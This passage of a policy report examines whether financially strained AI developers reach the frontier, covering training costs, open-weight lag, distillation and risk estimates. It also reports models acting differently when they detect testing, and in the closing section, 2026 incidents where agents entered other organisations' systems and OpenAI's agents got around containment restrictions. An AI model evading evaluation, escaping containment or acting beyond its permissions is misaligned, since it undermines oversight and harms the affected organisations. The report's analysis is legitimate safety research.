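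Chinese law is stricter in other respects, requiring developers to label AI-generated content and report incidents. The institute's reviewers for the December 2025 edition commended Chinese companies for practices that follow from those rules, according to Asia Financial. Developers on both sides seem to do the safety work that regulators will ask about. Mistral is the exception, since it still has no framework even though it is based in the European Union, where AI rules are comparatively strict.

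### Safety staff and testing time

A company's funding should affect its safety staffing and the time it spends on safety more directly than it affects its grades, but companies disclose little about staffing or time. In the survey, Z.ai reported ten or more technical staff in its Safety Center, who work on immediate product safety, such as filters and defences against attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their safety teams but didn't give their sizes.

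OpenAI's teams also study problems that no customer will notice soon, such as how to tell whether a model is scheming against its developer. That difference fits the prediction that a company with less money does only the safety work its customers and regulators can see. It may also be that a company behind the leaders has less need to study dangers that only the most capable models present. Without headcounts for several years, we can't tell whether Z.ai had a larger safety team before its cash ran down, or is building one now that it can afford to.

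The best-known account of shortened testing is about a company with plenty of money. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to look for dangers in its latest models, compared with about six months before the launch of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI had announced a $40 billion funding round that spring, so it could have afforded longer tests. It told the newspaper that automation had made its testing more efficient. That may be true of standard tests, but some dangers take time to find, and one person who had worked on GPT-4 said that testers discovered certain abilities only two months in.

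The 2026 survey suggests that long tests haven't come back. No company reported giving an outside tester more than three weeks of continuous access before a release. The options ranged from under one week to over five, and the two answers the Future of Life Institute published were both "more than two weeks". OpenAI also disclosed that outsiders had finished testing only after its own staff had begun using the model widely. Three weeks is still better than a few days, though these answers describe the longest access each company gave, not the usual access.

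Even the richest developers leave out some of the most informative tests. In a human uplift trial, some volunteers use an AI model and others use only ordinary tools, and researchers measure how much further the first group gets with a harmful task. This comes closer than any benchmark to showing how much a model would help an attacker. No company in the index had run such a trial on the flagship model that the institute assessed. Google could easily afford one, but recruiting and observing volunteers takes months, and a rival might release its model first if a developer waited for the results.

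Competition seems to have weakened promises too. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each pledged to pause development if their models came too close to certain dangers. All four have since softened or dropped those pledges, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do, according to the institute's report. These are the four highest-graded developers and among the richest, so a shortage of cash can't be the reason. They face the same pressure as the mines did in a boom, when time spent on safety meant lost production.

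## Whether a firm short of money can reach the frontier

A developer's safety work matters more when its models are among the most capable. Leading developers now spend billions of dollars on each generation of models, far more than a company with a few months of cash can afford. Following them is much cheaper, and several developers with a small fraction of their money have stayed within a year of them, sometimes within a few months, partly by learning from what the leaders had already done.

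### What a frontier model costs

The best-known cost is the final training run, which produces the model the developer releases. Before that run, the developer tests ideas on small models, uses other models to write training examples (synthetic data) and trains some models it never releases. It also has to pay staff, buy data and run the finished model for its users.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated what share of three developers' spending on research computing went to final runs. For MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total spending from the companies' listing documents and estimated the cost of training the models released about a quarter later. The OpenAI figures come from earlier work by Epoch AI, the research group that also published Denain and Wu's estimates.

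| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Research computing | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

These estimates are rough. About 40% of MiniMax's spending on final training runs went to one video generator, whose run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

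To price a run, Denain and Wu divide the number of calculations it needed by the number a chip completes in an hour, then multiply by the hourly rent:

cost = *C* / (*P* × *u* × 3600) × *r*

Here *C* is the total number of calculations, *P* is the chip's top speed in calculations per second, *u* is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice, and *r* is the hourly rent per chip. Epoch AI estimates that Z.ai's GLM-4.7, released in December 2025, took 4.4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. The chip in the formula has a top speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second. If it reached 25% of that speed and rented for $2 an hour, the training run would have taken 4.9 million chip-hours and cost about $10 million. Less favourable assumptions about speed and rent could raise this to $25 million.

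Z.ai was using up about $10 million a week at the time, so it could easily afford a run of that size. It used most of its research computing to work out what to put into the run.

This is also why some Chinese models seem so cheap. In December 2024, DeepSeek gave a training cost of $5.6 million for its V3 model, based on 2.8 million chip-hours at an assumed $2 each. News reports compared this with the billions that American companies were spending. But the figure covers only the final run and, according to DeepSeek's technical report, leaves out earlier research and experiments. If final runs took the same share of computing at DeepSeek as at Z.ai, the full bill for research computing would have been about $45 million. DeepSeek later gave a figure of $294,000 for its reasoning model R1, but that covers only the extra training on top of V3.

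Computing for research is the largest expense at all three of the developers whose spending Epoch AI has broken down.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research computing | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Computing to serve users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
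| Other | Included above | 27% | 15% |

The Anthropic column relies on press reports of the company's projections near the end of that year, so it is less certain than the other two. Training data has no separate line. Purchased data probably falls under "other", while the computing that produces synthetic data counts as research. Z.ai spent little on serving users because it mostly installed models on its customers' own computers.

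### Costs that grow faster than a start-up can

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Training costs have grown more slowly, at 3.5-fold each year, partly because the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 49% each year since 2023.

At that rate, training costs rise about twelvefold in two years, which is roughly how long start-ups go between funding rounds. A start-up that spent $10 million on its final training run after one round would need more than $120 million for the same run after the next round to keep its share of the leaders' spending. If its investors gave it only three times as much as before, it would fall behind even though its business was growing.

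The leaders' total spending is rising at a similar pace. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that quarterly rate, the hypothetical developer's $60 million in cash would last about 13 hours.

Anthropic also had to plan well ahead. It linked its rising revenue per dollar of computing to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion on computing. Serving paying customers accounted for $2.38 billion of this and free use for at most $640 million, leaving at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of its models.

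Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026), though Tom's Hardware puts its contracts at roughly $800 billion. Its five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the equipment arrives, more than twice its annualized revenue in spring 2026. A developer that can't promise payments years ahead has to rent whatever capacity is left.

### How far behind the followers are

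Most measurements of the gap compare open-weight models with models whose weights are private. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from January to late May 2026, they took the best open-weight model and found the most recent leading model that it had plausibly matched. The average lag was four months, slightly longer than the three months they reported for 2023 to 2025.

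The test was generous to open-weight models. Edwards and Emberson varied the benchmark results at random many times, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of trials. When they required it to have the higher actual score, the delay rose to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, which takes the leaders nearly seven months to gain at their recent pace of 14 points a year. Even six months may understate the delay, because developers sometimes hold back their best models and Edwards and Emberson could compare only released ones.

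In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far leading open-weight models trail the frontier in cyberattack skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. On these tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a leading model from five months earlier.

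AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model about as old as Opus 4.5 that wasn't at the frontier even when it was new. AISI puts more weight on the short tasks because it has many more of them.

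The gap of four to seven months was smaller than the six to ten months AISI had found for most of 2025, but it may since have grown again. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in its cyber index, six to seven months behind. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, which could explain the change. But the longer gap also fits AISI's earlier warning that open-weight models might not keep up with the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap that widens and narrows as rivals copy each new advance.

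The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar view of GLM-5.2, judging it probably the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release but significantly weaker than the best private American models. The Decoder reported that when CAISI and AISI later tested Kimi K3 together, it beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of general ability in September 2026, while the best open-weight models, from Xiaomi, Z.ai and Moonshot, scored between 44 and 46. Mistral's trillion-parameter Large 4 scored 38, according to *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026). That was the best result for any developer outside the United States and China.

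A gap in points doesn't translate directly into months, because an open-weight model can quickly match an earlier leader and still score well below the current one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a programmer's analysis of the same firm's scores, found that in June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 had matched a private model only 3.4 months older, but the best private model was already nine points ahead.

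None of these measurements compares rich developers with poor ones, because some open-weight developers, such as Alibaba, are rich. Z.ai is more informative because its finances are known. The table uses Epoch AI data to compare the ECI scores of three Z.ai models with the highest score of any released model at the time.

| Z.ai model | Release date | Score | Highest score at the time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
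| GLM-4.7 | 22 December 2025 | 144.6 | 154.2 | 9.6 |
| GLM-5 | 11 February 2026 | 146.6 | 155.9 | 9.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | 157.7 | 7.8 |

When Z.ai released GLM-4.7, it had enough of its own cash to last eight months and was about eight months behind the frontier. GLM-5.1 scored the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released exactly eight months earlier. The gap shrank slightly after Z.ai's listing in January, but each score is uncertain by several points, so the change may be due to chance. Z.ai also had a large line of unused bank credit throughout, which a truly cash-strapped developer would lack.

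### Inventing a cheaper method

Followers have far less computing power than the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether such "compute-poor" developers can make up for a tenfold disadvantage. A compute-poor developer isn't necessarily short of money. MiniMax, for example, had enough cash to last three years.

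If the computing used for frontier training grows fivefold each year, it grows tenfold in about 17 months. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing would therefore be about 17 months late if it only waited until it could afford today's training run. The measured delays are much shorter, so followers must be making up part of the difference in other ways.

A better method is the only one of these ways that could put a developer in front while it was still poor. DeepSeek showed that a follower can invent useful methods. Its multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of a long text. Its group relative policy optimisation trains a model by comparing several of its own answers to the same question, without needing a second model to estimate how good each one is. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computing as OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning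 model, although the figure for o1 is a guess.

A shortage of computing gives researchers a reason to look for such savings and try risky ideas, but it also limits how many ideas they can test. Suppose a serious test costs $5 million and one idea in 20 works. The hypothetical developer with $60 million could test 12 ideas if it spent money on nothing else, and would have a 46% chance of at least one success. A developer with $5 billion could test a thousand and expect about 50 to work.

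Some inventions help large developers more than small ones. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, gives greater savings as training runs get bigger. Rich developers can also afford more of the best researchers. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Two large developers, OpenAI and Google, produced most of the major advances, including the transformer and reasoning models.

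A developer short of money that found a better method would probably lose its advantage soon. If it published the method, the leaders could use it with ten times the computing power. If it kept the method secret, rivals would still know that something had worked and could look for it themselves. Several developers built reasoning models within months of o1, some of them with several times less computing power. A new method could give the developer a lead of perhaps a few months, which it would have to use to raise money.

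### Copying and adapting

Most followers gain from other people's discoveries. Researchers change jobs, talk to each other, and learn from published results which problems are worth their time. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

A developer that relies on copying the leader stays behind. Even if it understood a new model perfectly on the day of release, it would have to train its own, which might take three months, and the leader would use that time to work on its next model. Rich developers also copy poor ones, especially when the poor ones publish their work.

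If copying replaced most experiments, followers would spend a much larger share of their computing on final runs than the leaders do. MiniMax seems to do so, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu say that three companies are too few to support a firm conclusion. At least in Z.ai's case, copying hasn't removed the cost of finding out what works.

A poorer developer can skip the final training run by adapting an open-weight model, as Nous Research did for less than 1% of a funding round. Even a company with a few thousand dollars to spend on computing can get a model this way that may be only half a year behind the frontier. But the open-weight model already trails the leaders, and brief extra training rarely closes the gap, as the results for Hermes 3 suggest. An adapted model can lead only in a narrow field, for example if the developer has unusual medical records to train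 it on.

A developer that adapts open models also depends on other companies continuing to release them. Mark Zuckerberg published a defence of open models in July 2024, but Meta later kept its Muse Spark model private. Alibaba has also kept some recent models private, while Baidu moved towards open release after DeepSeek's success with R1. If the best open-weight developers stopped releasing their models, developers that adapt them would fall steadily further behind.

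### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The original technique uses the stronger model's probabilities for every possible next word. Outsiders usually see only a commercial model's text, so they send it many requests and train their own model on the answers.

When DeepSeek released R1, it also used R1's answers to train several versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table gives Epoch AI's reported results. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each word, so R1's total parameter count is much larger than the figure shown.

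| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | General mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, trained on R1's answers | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Same method | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Same method | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Same method | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

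Every student model scored below the teacher, and the smallest lost the most. The students' scores were much closer to the teacher's on general mathematics than on science questions. Distillation therefore looks more powerful when judged by a single mathematics test.

Across a wider range of tests, the savings seem to be several-fold. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text. Its developers also used other improvements, so distillation alone probably saved less than that. OpenAI distils its "mini" models from its larger ones, and people comparing answers preferred the full GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. On ECI, GPT-5 mini scored 4.4 points lower.

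Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably narrows a tenfold gap in computing power but doesn't close it. If distillation made a follower's computing power four times as effective, the remaining gap would be 2.5-fold. The computing power used in the leaders' training runs grows by that much in about seven months, which would put the follower about seven months behind. This crude estimate is close to the measured delays.

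The data for distillation is cheap compared with a training run. Distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, that would cost $60,000, which a developer in serious financial trouble could afford.

In early 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on a large scale. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, the most of the three. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax's exchanges could have supplied 100 billion tokens, about 25 times what distilling R1 requires. At the same assumed price, those tokens would have cost $1.5 million. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in January 2025.

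DeepSeek responded to the earlier complaint in its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1. It said it had trained the underlying V3 model on ordinary web pages and electronic books, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and hadn't deliberately copied those models. The same explanation could apply to Z.ai's GLM-5, which often calls itself Claude. That might be a sign that Z.ai used Claude's answers in training, but Denain and Wu give it little weight because the web is full of text that Claude wrote. A defender of distillation could also point out that American developers trained their models on books and websites without asking the owners.

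The accusation against MiniMax is more specific because Anthropic can see the traffic on its own service. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and outsiders can't check how MiniMax used the answers. Even if the accusation is true, it isn't evidence that a shortage of money leads developers to distil, because MiniMax had plenty of cash and distillation saves money for any developer that is behind.

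Distillation is a poor way to take the lead. The follower needs a stronger model to learn from, and the leader can limit access to its best one or close suspicious accounts. Learning to reason through a wide range of long tasks also takes reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through its own trial and error, and the follower has to pay for that itself. A distilled model may do well on popular benchmarks but worse elsewhere. The Decoder suggests that distillation may help explain why Kimi K3 did poorly on the hardest cyber tasks.

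### Computing from a patron or a state

A company with no money can still train a large model if someone else, usually a cloud company, supplies the chips. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell Claude to their customers, while also competing with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Their support helped Anthropic, then a young company, reach the frontier.

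A cloud company with spare chips might prefer to let a promising start-up use them in return for shares. There is enough hardware for such deals, since Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably isn't used by the five frontier developers with the most resources. But a start-up can reach the frontier this way only if its backer is willing to spend billions, and a developer with that much assured support isn't short of money.

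The arrangement can also fail suddenly. A patron that is also a competitor might decide to keep its chips for its own models, leaving the developer no time to find a replacement. Stability AI faced a milder version of this risk when Amazon reportedly threatened to cut off its servers over unpaid bills.

Governments offer smaller amounts. India subsidises chip rental for start-ups, and the European Union gives start-ups access to public supercomputers. Such schemes can pay for adapting a model or training a modest one. To reach the frontier this way, a start-up would need a government willing to match the leading AI firms' budgets for years.

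Chinese developers have another difficulty, because American export controls restrict which chips they can buy, whatever their budget. Some chips get through anyway. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, which is less than Anthropic spent on research computing in 2025. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four.

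### Developers that gave up

Some start-ups with hundreds of millions of dollars have stopped trying to build frontier models. Inflection, an American chatbot company, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023. In March 2024 it released a model that it said was close to GPT-4, the leading model of the previous year. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Inflection then turned to selling AI tools to businesses.

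Adept, which was building AI agents for office work, had raised about $415 million. In June 2024 Amazon hired its chief executive and several of his colleagues, and licensed its technology. Adept said that continuing to train its own general models would have meant focusing heavily on raising money. Neither Adept nor Character.AI, which made an agreement with Google that August, had run out of cash when it made its deal.

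Several Chinese start-ups made a similar choice, moving from building base models, the general models that others adapt, to adapting other companies' models. In early 2025, Kai-Fu Lee's company 01.AI said it would no longer train the largest models, and it later built products on DeepSeek's. Baichuan narrowed its work to medicine and built its M2 medical model by adapting one of Alibaba's.

Such exits make it less likely that a desperate developer will reach the frontier, because its managers can sell the team or switch to cheaper work before the money is gone. The threat of running out of cash may therefore lead to an exit rather than a reckless release. But a sale depends on a buyer wanting the staff, and Stability AI spent months looking for one.

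The two kinds of exit probably affect safety work differently. Researchers who move to Microsoft or Amazon join companies that can afford a full set of tests. A start-up that switches to adapting open-weight models may assume that the original developer has already done the safety work. That assumption is risky because further training can weaken a model's refusals.

### When a poor developer gets close

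The absence of cash-strapped developers at the frontier doesn't prove that one can't get there. Investors look for companies whose models are catching up, so success tends to bring in money, and a developer may no longer be short of it by the time it appears near the top of a ranking. Z.ai and MiniMax went public within weeks of releasing competitive models, and DeepSeek has attracted investors too.

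Anthropic is the most extreme example. According to Mowshowitz, it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. By those figures, it used only about $10 billion of outside money to reach the frontier and build its business. That is far more than a start-up with a year of cash could spend, but far less than one would guess from the leaders' current budgets. Customers' payments covered much of the rest of its spending.

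A developer that has just become rich may keep the habits it formed when it was short of money. Its founders usually stay in charge. Mowshowitz reports, for example, that Anthropic's founders will largely control the company indefinitely through a special class of share. Staff who joined when releases were rushed may keep rushing them, and customers who chose a less restricted product may object if it changes, as Stable Diffusion's users did.

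New money also takes time to affect what a company does. Z.ai released GLM-5 34 days after its listing, so it must have done most of the training, and any early safety tests, on its old budget. A developer that catches up quickly can therefore have a very capable model while it still has a start-up's safety staff.

There are also reasons to expect the habits to fade. A richer company has more to lose in court, and a listed one has to describe its risks to investors. Large business customers ask more questions than early users do. If a shortage of money was the only reason for weak safety work, it should improve once the company can pay for it.

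Z.ai's AI Safety Index score hadn't risen five months after its listing, but that was too soon to tell whether its old habits would last. The mid-2027 score, about 18 months after the listing, would be a fairer test if the company answers the institute's survey again.

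## How much danger a developer behind the frontier adds

A developer that never leads can still build a dangerous model, because a hacker who wants to break into a hospital's computers needs only a model good enough for the job. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes the frontier from a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid or make smallpox. Any fixed capability gets cheaper over time, even though reaching the frontier costs more each year. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

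*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of falling costs. More developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer gets better performance for the same money (the performance effect). The leaders benefit too, so they tend to stay ahead and discover new dangers first. Smaller companies reach the same capability later, and eventually individuals do too.

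Specialised models are a possible exception. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about a thousandth of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-3, a language model from the same year. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar biological tools could help someone develop a weapon. A small developer could therefore be the first to reach a dangerous capability in a narrow field, even if its models are far behind in general ability.

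### The falling cost of a fixed capability

If the cost of a capability falls by a factor of *k* each year, the number of years it takes to fall from *C*₀ to *C*₁ is

*t* = ln(*C*₀ / *C*₁) / ln *k*

Suppose the first model able to do some serious harm costs $500 million to train, about what OpenAI spent on all its final training runs in 2024. A developer that can spend only $10 million, roughly the cost of Z.ai's run for GLM-4.7, can't train an equally capable model until the cost falls fiftyfold.

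Three studies give very different values for *k*. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a sixfold fall a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives the highest figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which are 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the results.

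| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing needed | Wait for a fiftyfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 3.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2.2 years |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 1.4 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | About 1 year |

These rates cover only computing and don't account for chips getting cheaper. If performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year, the longest wait in the table falls from 3.6 years to 2.6. But the calculation leaves out research, which cost Z.ai several times as much as its final training runs.

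A developer has a much shorter wait if another company releases the weights of a model with the same capability, because it can adapt that model straight away. The table is therefore a guide to the wait for a developer that has to train the model itself.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The three studies measured different things. The 2024 paper used 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, and judged them by how well they predicted the next word in standard collections of text. It fitted a formula in which errors fall as models and training data grow, and each unit of either counts for more every year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was about 5 to 14 months. The paper left out post-training, the work done on a model after it learns from its main body of text. Post-training has since produced large gains in reasoning.

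The 2025 paper put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. It then separated gains due to more computing from gains due to better methods and data. The yearly saving is

*k* = exp(Δ*b* / *s*)

where Δ*b* is the yearly rise in capability that extra computing can't explain, and *s* is how much capability rises with the logarithm of computing. With the paper's values of 0.297 and 0.168, *k* is about 6. But *s* came from only 12 models, in three generations of Meta's Llama. The first generation alone implies a 5-fold yearly saving, the second 4-fold and the third 20-fold. The full range was from 1 to 50, and at 1 the cost would never fall.

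MIRI used a simpler method. For each level of capability, it found the model that had reached that level with the least computing so far, then drew a line through the successive records from 2023 to 2025. Some of these lines rest on only two or three models. The line for one level implied that the computing needed fell 2-fold a year, and the line for another implied 30,000-fold. Part of the problem is that an inefficient model can be the first to reach a level. Grok 3 set the starting point for one line, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less computing, although nobody had discovered a far better method in that week.

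Distillation explains another part of the difference. The 2025 paper left distilled models out of its main analysis because the computing used to train the larger teacher model isn't counted in the student's total. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* includes them, on the grounds that developers will use existing models to train new ones. Including them is better for estimating a follower's wait, since the follower doesn't have to train the teacher, but wrong for estimating how fast the leaders could progress with a fixed amount of computing.

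As a check, the MIRI post compares two of Alibaba's Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The later one was more capable and took about a tenth as much computing to train, equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction a year. However, it is a reasoning model, which uses more computing to answer each question. Commenters also pointed out that newer models may do well partly because their developers trained them with the benchmarks in mind. Both would make the computing needed for a dangerous capability appear to fall faster than it does.

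The saving may depend on how much computing a developer uses. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains it measured to the switch from an older design to the transformer, which helps more in larger training runs. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computing than the older design in a tiny experiment, and 26 times less in one 30 times larger. This suggests that hobbyists gain less than the headline rates imply. The smaller gain at small scale is less of an obstacle for a start-up with $10 million, because GLM-4.7's training run was more than 100 million times larger than either experiment.

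Epoch AI's newsletter puts the yearly saving at about 10-fold, with an 80% chance that it is between 2-fold and 50-fold. MIRI's best guess is 20-fold, with a range of 2 to 200. The developer with $10 million would wait 1.7 years at a 10-fold saving and 1.3 years at 20-fold. At 2-fold it would wait 5.6 years, which is probably longer than its investors would accept. A follower that can learn from other companies' models seems most likely to wait between one and two years, but the evidence is too weak to rule out a wait several times longer.

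### Adding up the risks

Suppose each developer has a probability *p* of causing serious harm in a given year, and that one developer's accident doesn't make another's more or less likely. The chance that at least one of them causes serious harm is

1 − Π(1 − *p*)

where Π means multiplying together every developer's chance of getting through the year safely. The numbers in the table are invented to show how the formula works. Each row includes three leaders with a risk of 1% each.

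| Followers | Chance of at least one serious harm |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| Ten at 0.2% each | 4.9% |
| Eight at 0.2% and two at 3% | 10.2% |
| Ten at 3% each | 28% |

A follower can matter even if it is less dangerous than a leader. Ten followers with a risk of 0.3% each would together add about as much danger as the three leaders. If just two of the ten were careless, the total would more than double.

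These results depend heavily on the risk assigned to each follower, which nobody has measured. The last row assumes that a follower is three times as dangerous as a leader and 15 times as dangerous as a follower in the second row. The studies of factories and airlines found much smaller effects, roughly 5 to 12%. If a shortage of cash raised each follower's risk by 12%, from 0.2% to 0.224%, the total would rise only from 4.9% to 5.1%. For the total to approach 28%, a shortage of cash would have to affect AI developers far more than it affected those firms. This could happen if a developer dropped the only test that would have revealed a dangerous capability.

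The developers' risks are also unlikely to be independent. If ten followers adapt the same open-weight model, they may all inherit the same flaw. In the extreme case, either all ten cause harm or none does. With a 3% risk for the group, the total would then be 5.9% instead of 28%, although the harm might be larger because ten companies would cause it at once.

The formula suits accidents better than deliberate misuse. An attacker needs only one model that will help, and will choose the most useful one available. Once anyone can download a capable model without safeguards, a second model like it gives attackers little they didn't already have. Most of the added danger therefore comes from the first developer to release a capability without safeguards.

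A cash-strapped developer is unlikely to be that first one while richer companies such as Alibaba release strong open-weight models. The cash-strapped developer would matter more if those companies kept their models private or made the models' safeguards much harder to remove. It could also add danger by building easy-to-use tools that help an attacker who couldn't set up an open-weight model alone.

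### Time for defenders to prepare

A leader has usually shown that a dangerous model is possible before a follower can build one. Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer", because it lets people prepare for a capability that attackers will soon have. Owners of power grids and water systems could improve security, and software companies could use the leading models to find and fix flaws. To prepare for biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, watch for outbreaks and stockpile protective equipment.

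*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) divides measures for reducing harm from AI into avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance makes a harmful use less likely, defence blocks or weakens an attack, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. For a hospital, these might mean stronger penalties for hackers, better-protected computers, and backups that let doctors keep working after an attack. None of them depends on which company built the attacker's model, so they also work when that company ignores every safety rule.

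Leading developers can help reduce this danger because they still have better models. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a leading model could find a software flaw before attackers with weaker models do. This advantage shrinks if extra capability stops being useful. For example, if both models can find every flaw in a program, the defender gains nothing from having the more capable one.

The best open-weight developers are four to seven months behind the leaders, while a company that has to train its own model for $10 million might need a year or two to match the leaders' current models. Defenders have to plan for the shorter period, because the first company to release the weights of a model with a given capability makes that capability available to everyone.

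Some of that time may pass before anyone starts preparing. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly behave differently when they detect they are being tested, so their developers may miss a dangerous capability. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) reports that government institutes had no way to track the systems that companies used only internally for research. If a leader is six months ahead but takes three months to discover and report a danger, defenders have only three months left.

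A few months' warning may not be enough to prepare for a biological threat. In 2025, several leading companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. This warned governments that other developers' models might soon reach the same level. But Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very good protein-predicting model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Finding, testing and manufacturing a treatment also takes time.

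Open weights make a mistake harder to correct because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Defenders have to prepare for a dangerous model indefinitely, and someone may later find a way to make it more capable. Government tests may not help either, because the American government told developers that its planned voluntary testing scheme wouldn't cover open-weight models (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*).

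*Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) predicts that the spread of a capability will involve far more companies, governments and individuals than frontier development does, which would make it less visible to regulators. It also predicts that the spread will be gradual, which would give society more chance to notice small harms before large ones occur.

Toner thinks adaptation is a better plan than trying to permanently stop a capability from spreading, but she doesn't claim that it will always work, since several new threats could arrive at once or the necessary defences could prove too difficult. She is also less hopeful about AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of defending themselves against something more capable than they are. Even if a leading developer controlled its own system, that wouldn't protect anyone from a follower that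 built a similar one carelessly.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all acknowledged that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. OpenAI's agents got around restrictions meant to contain them, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. The other three companies said faulty test set-ups had left their models connected to the internet. OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have affected them, though many cases were less serious.

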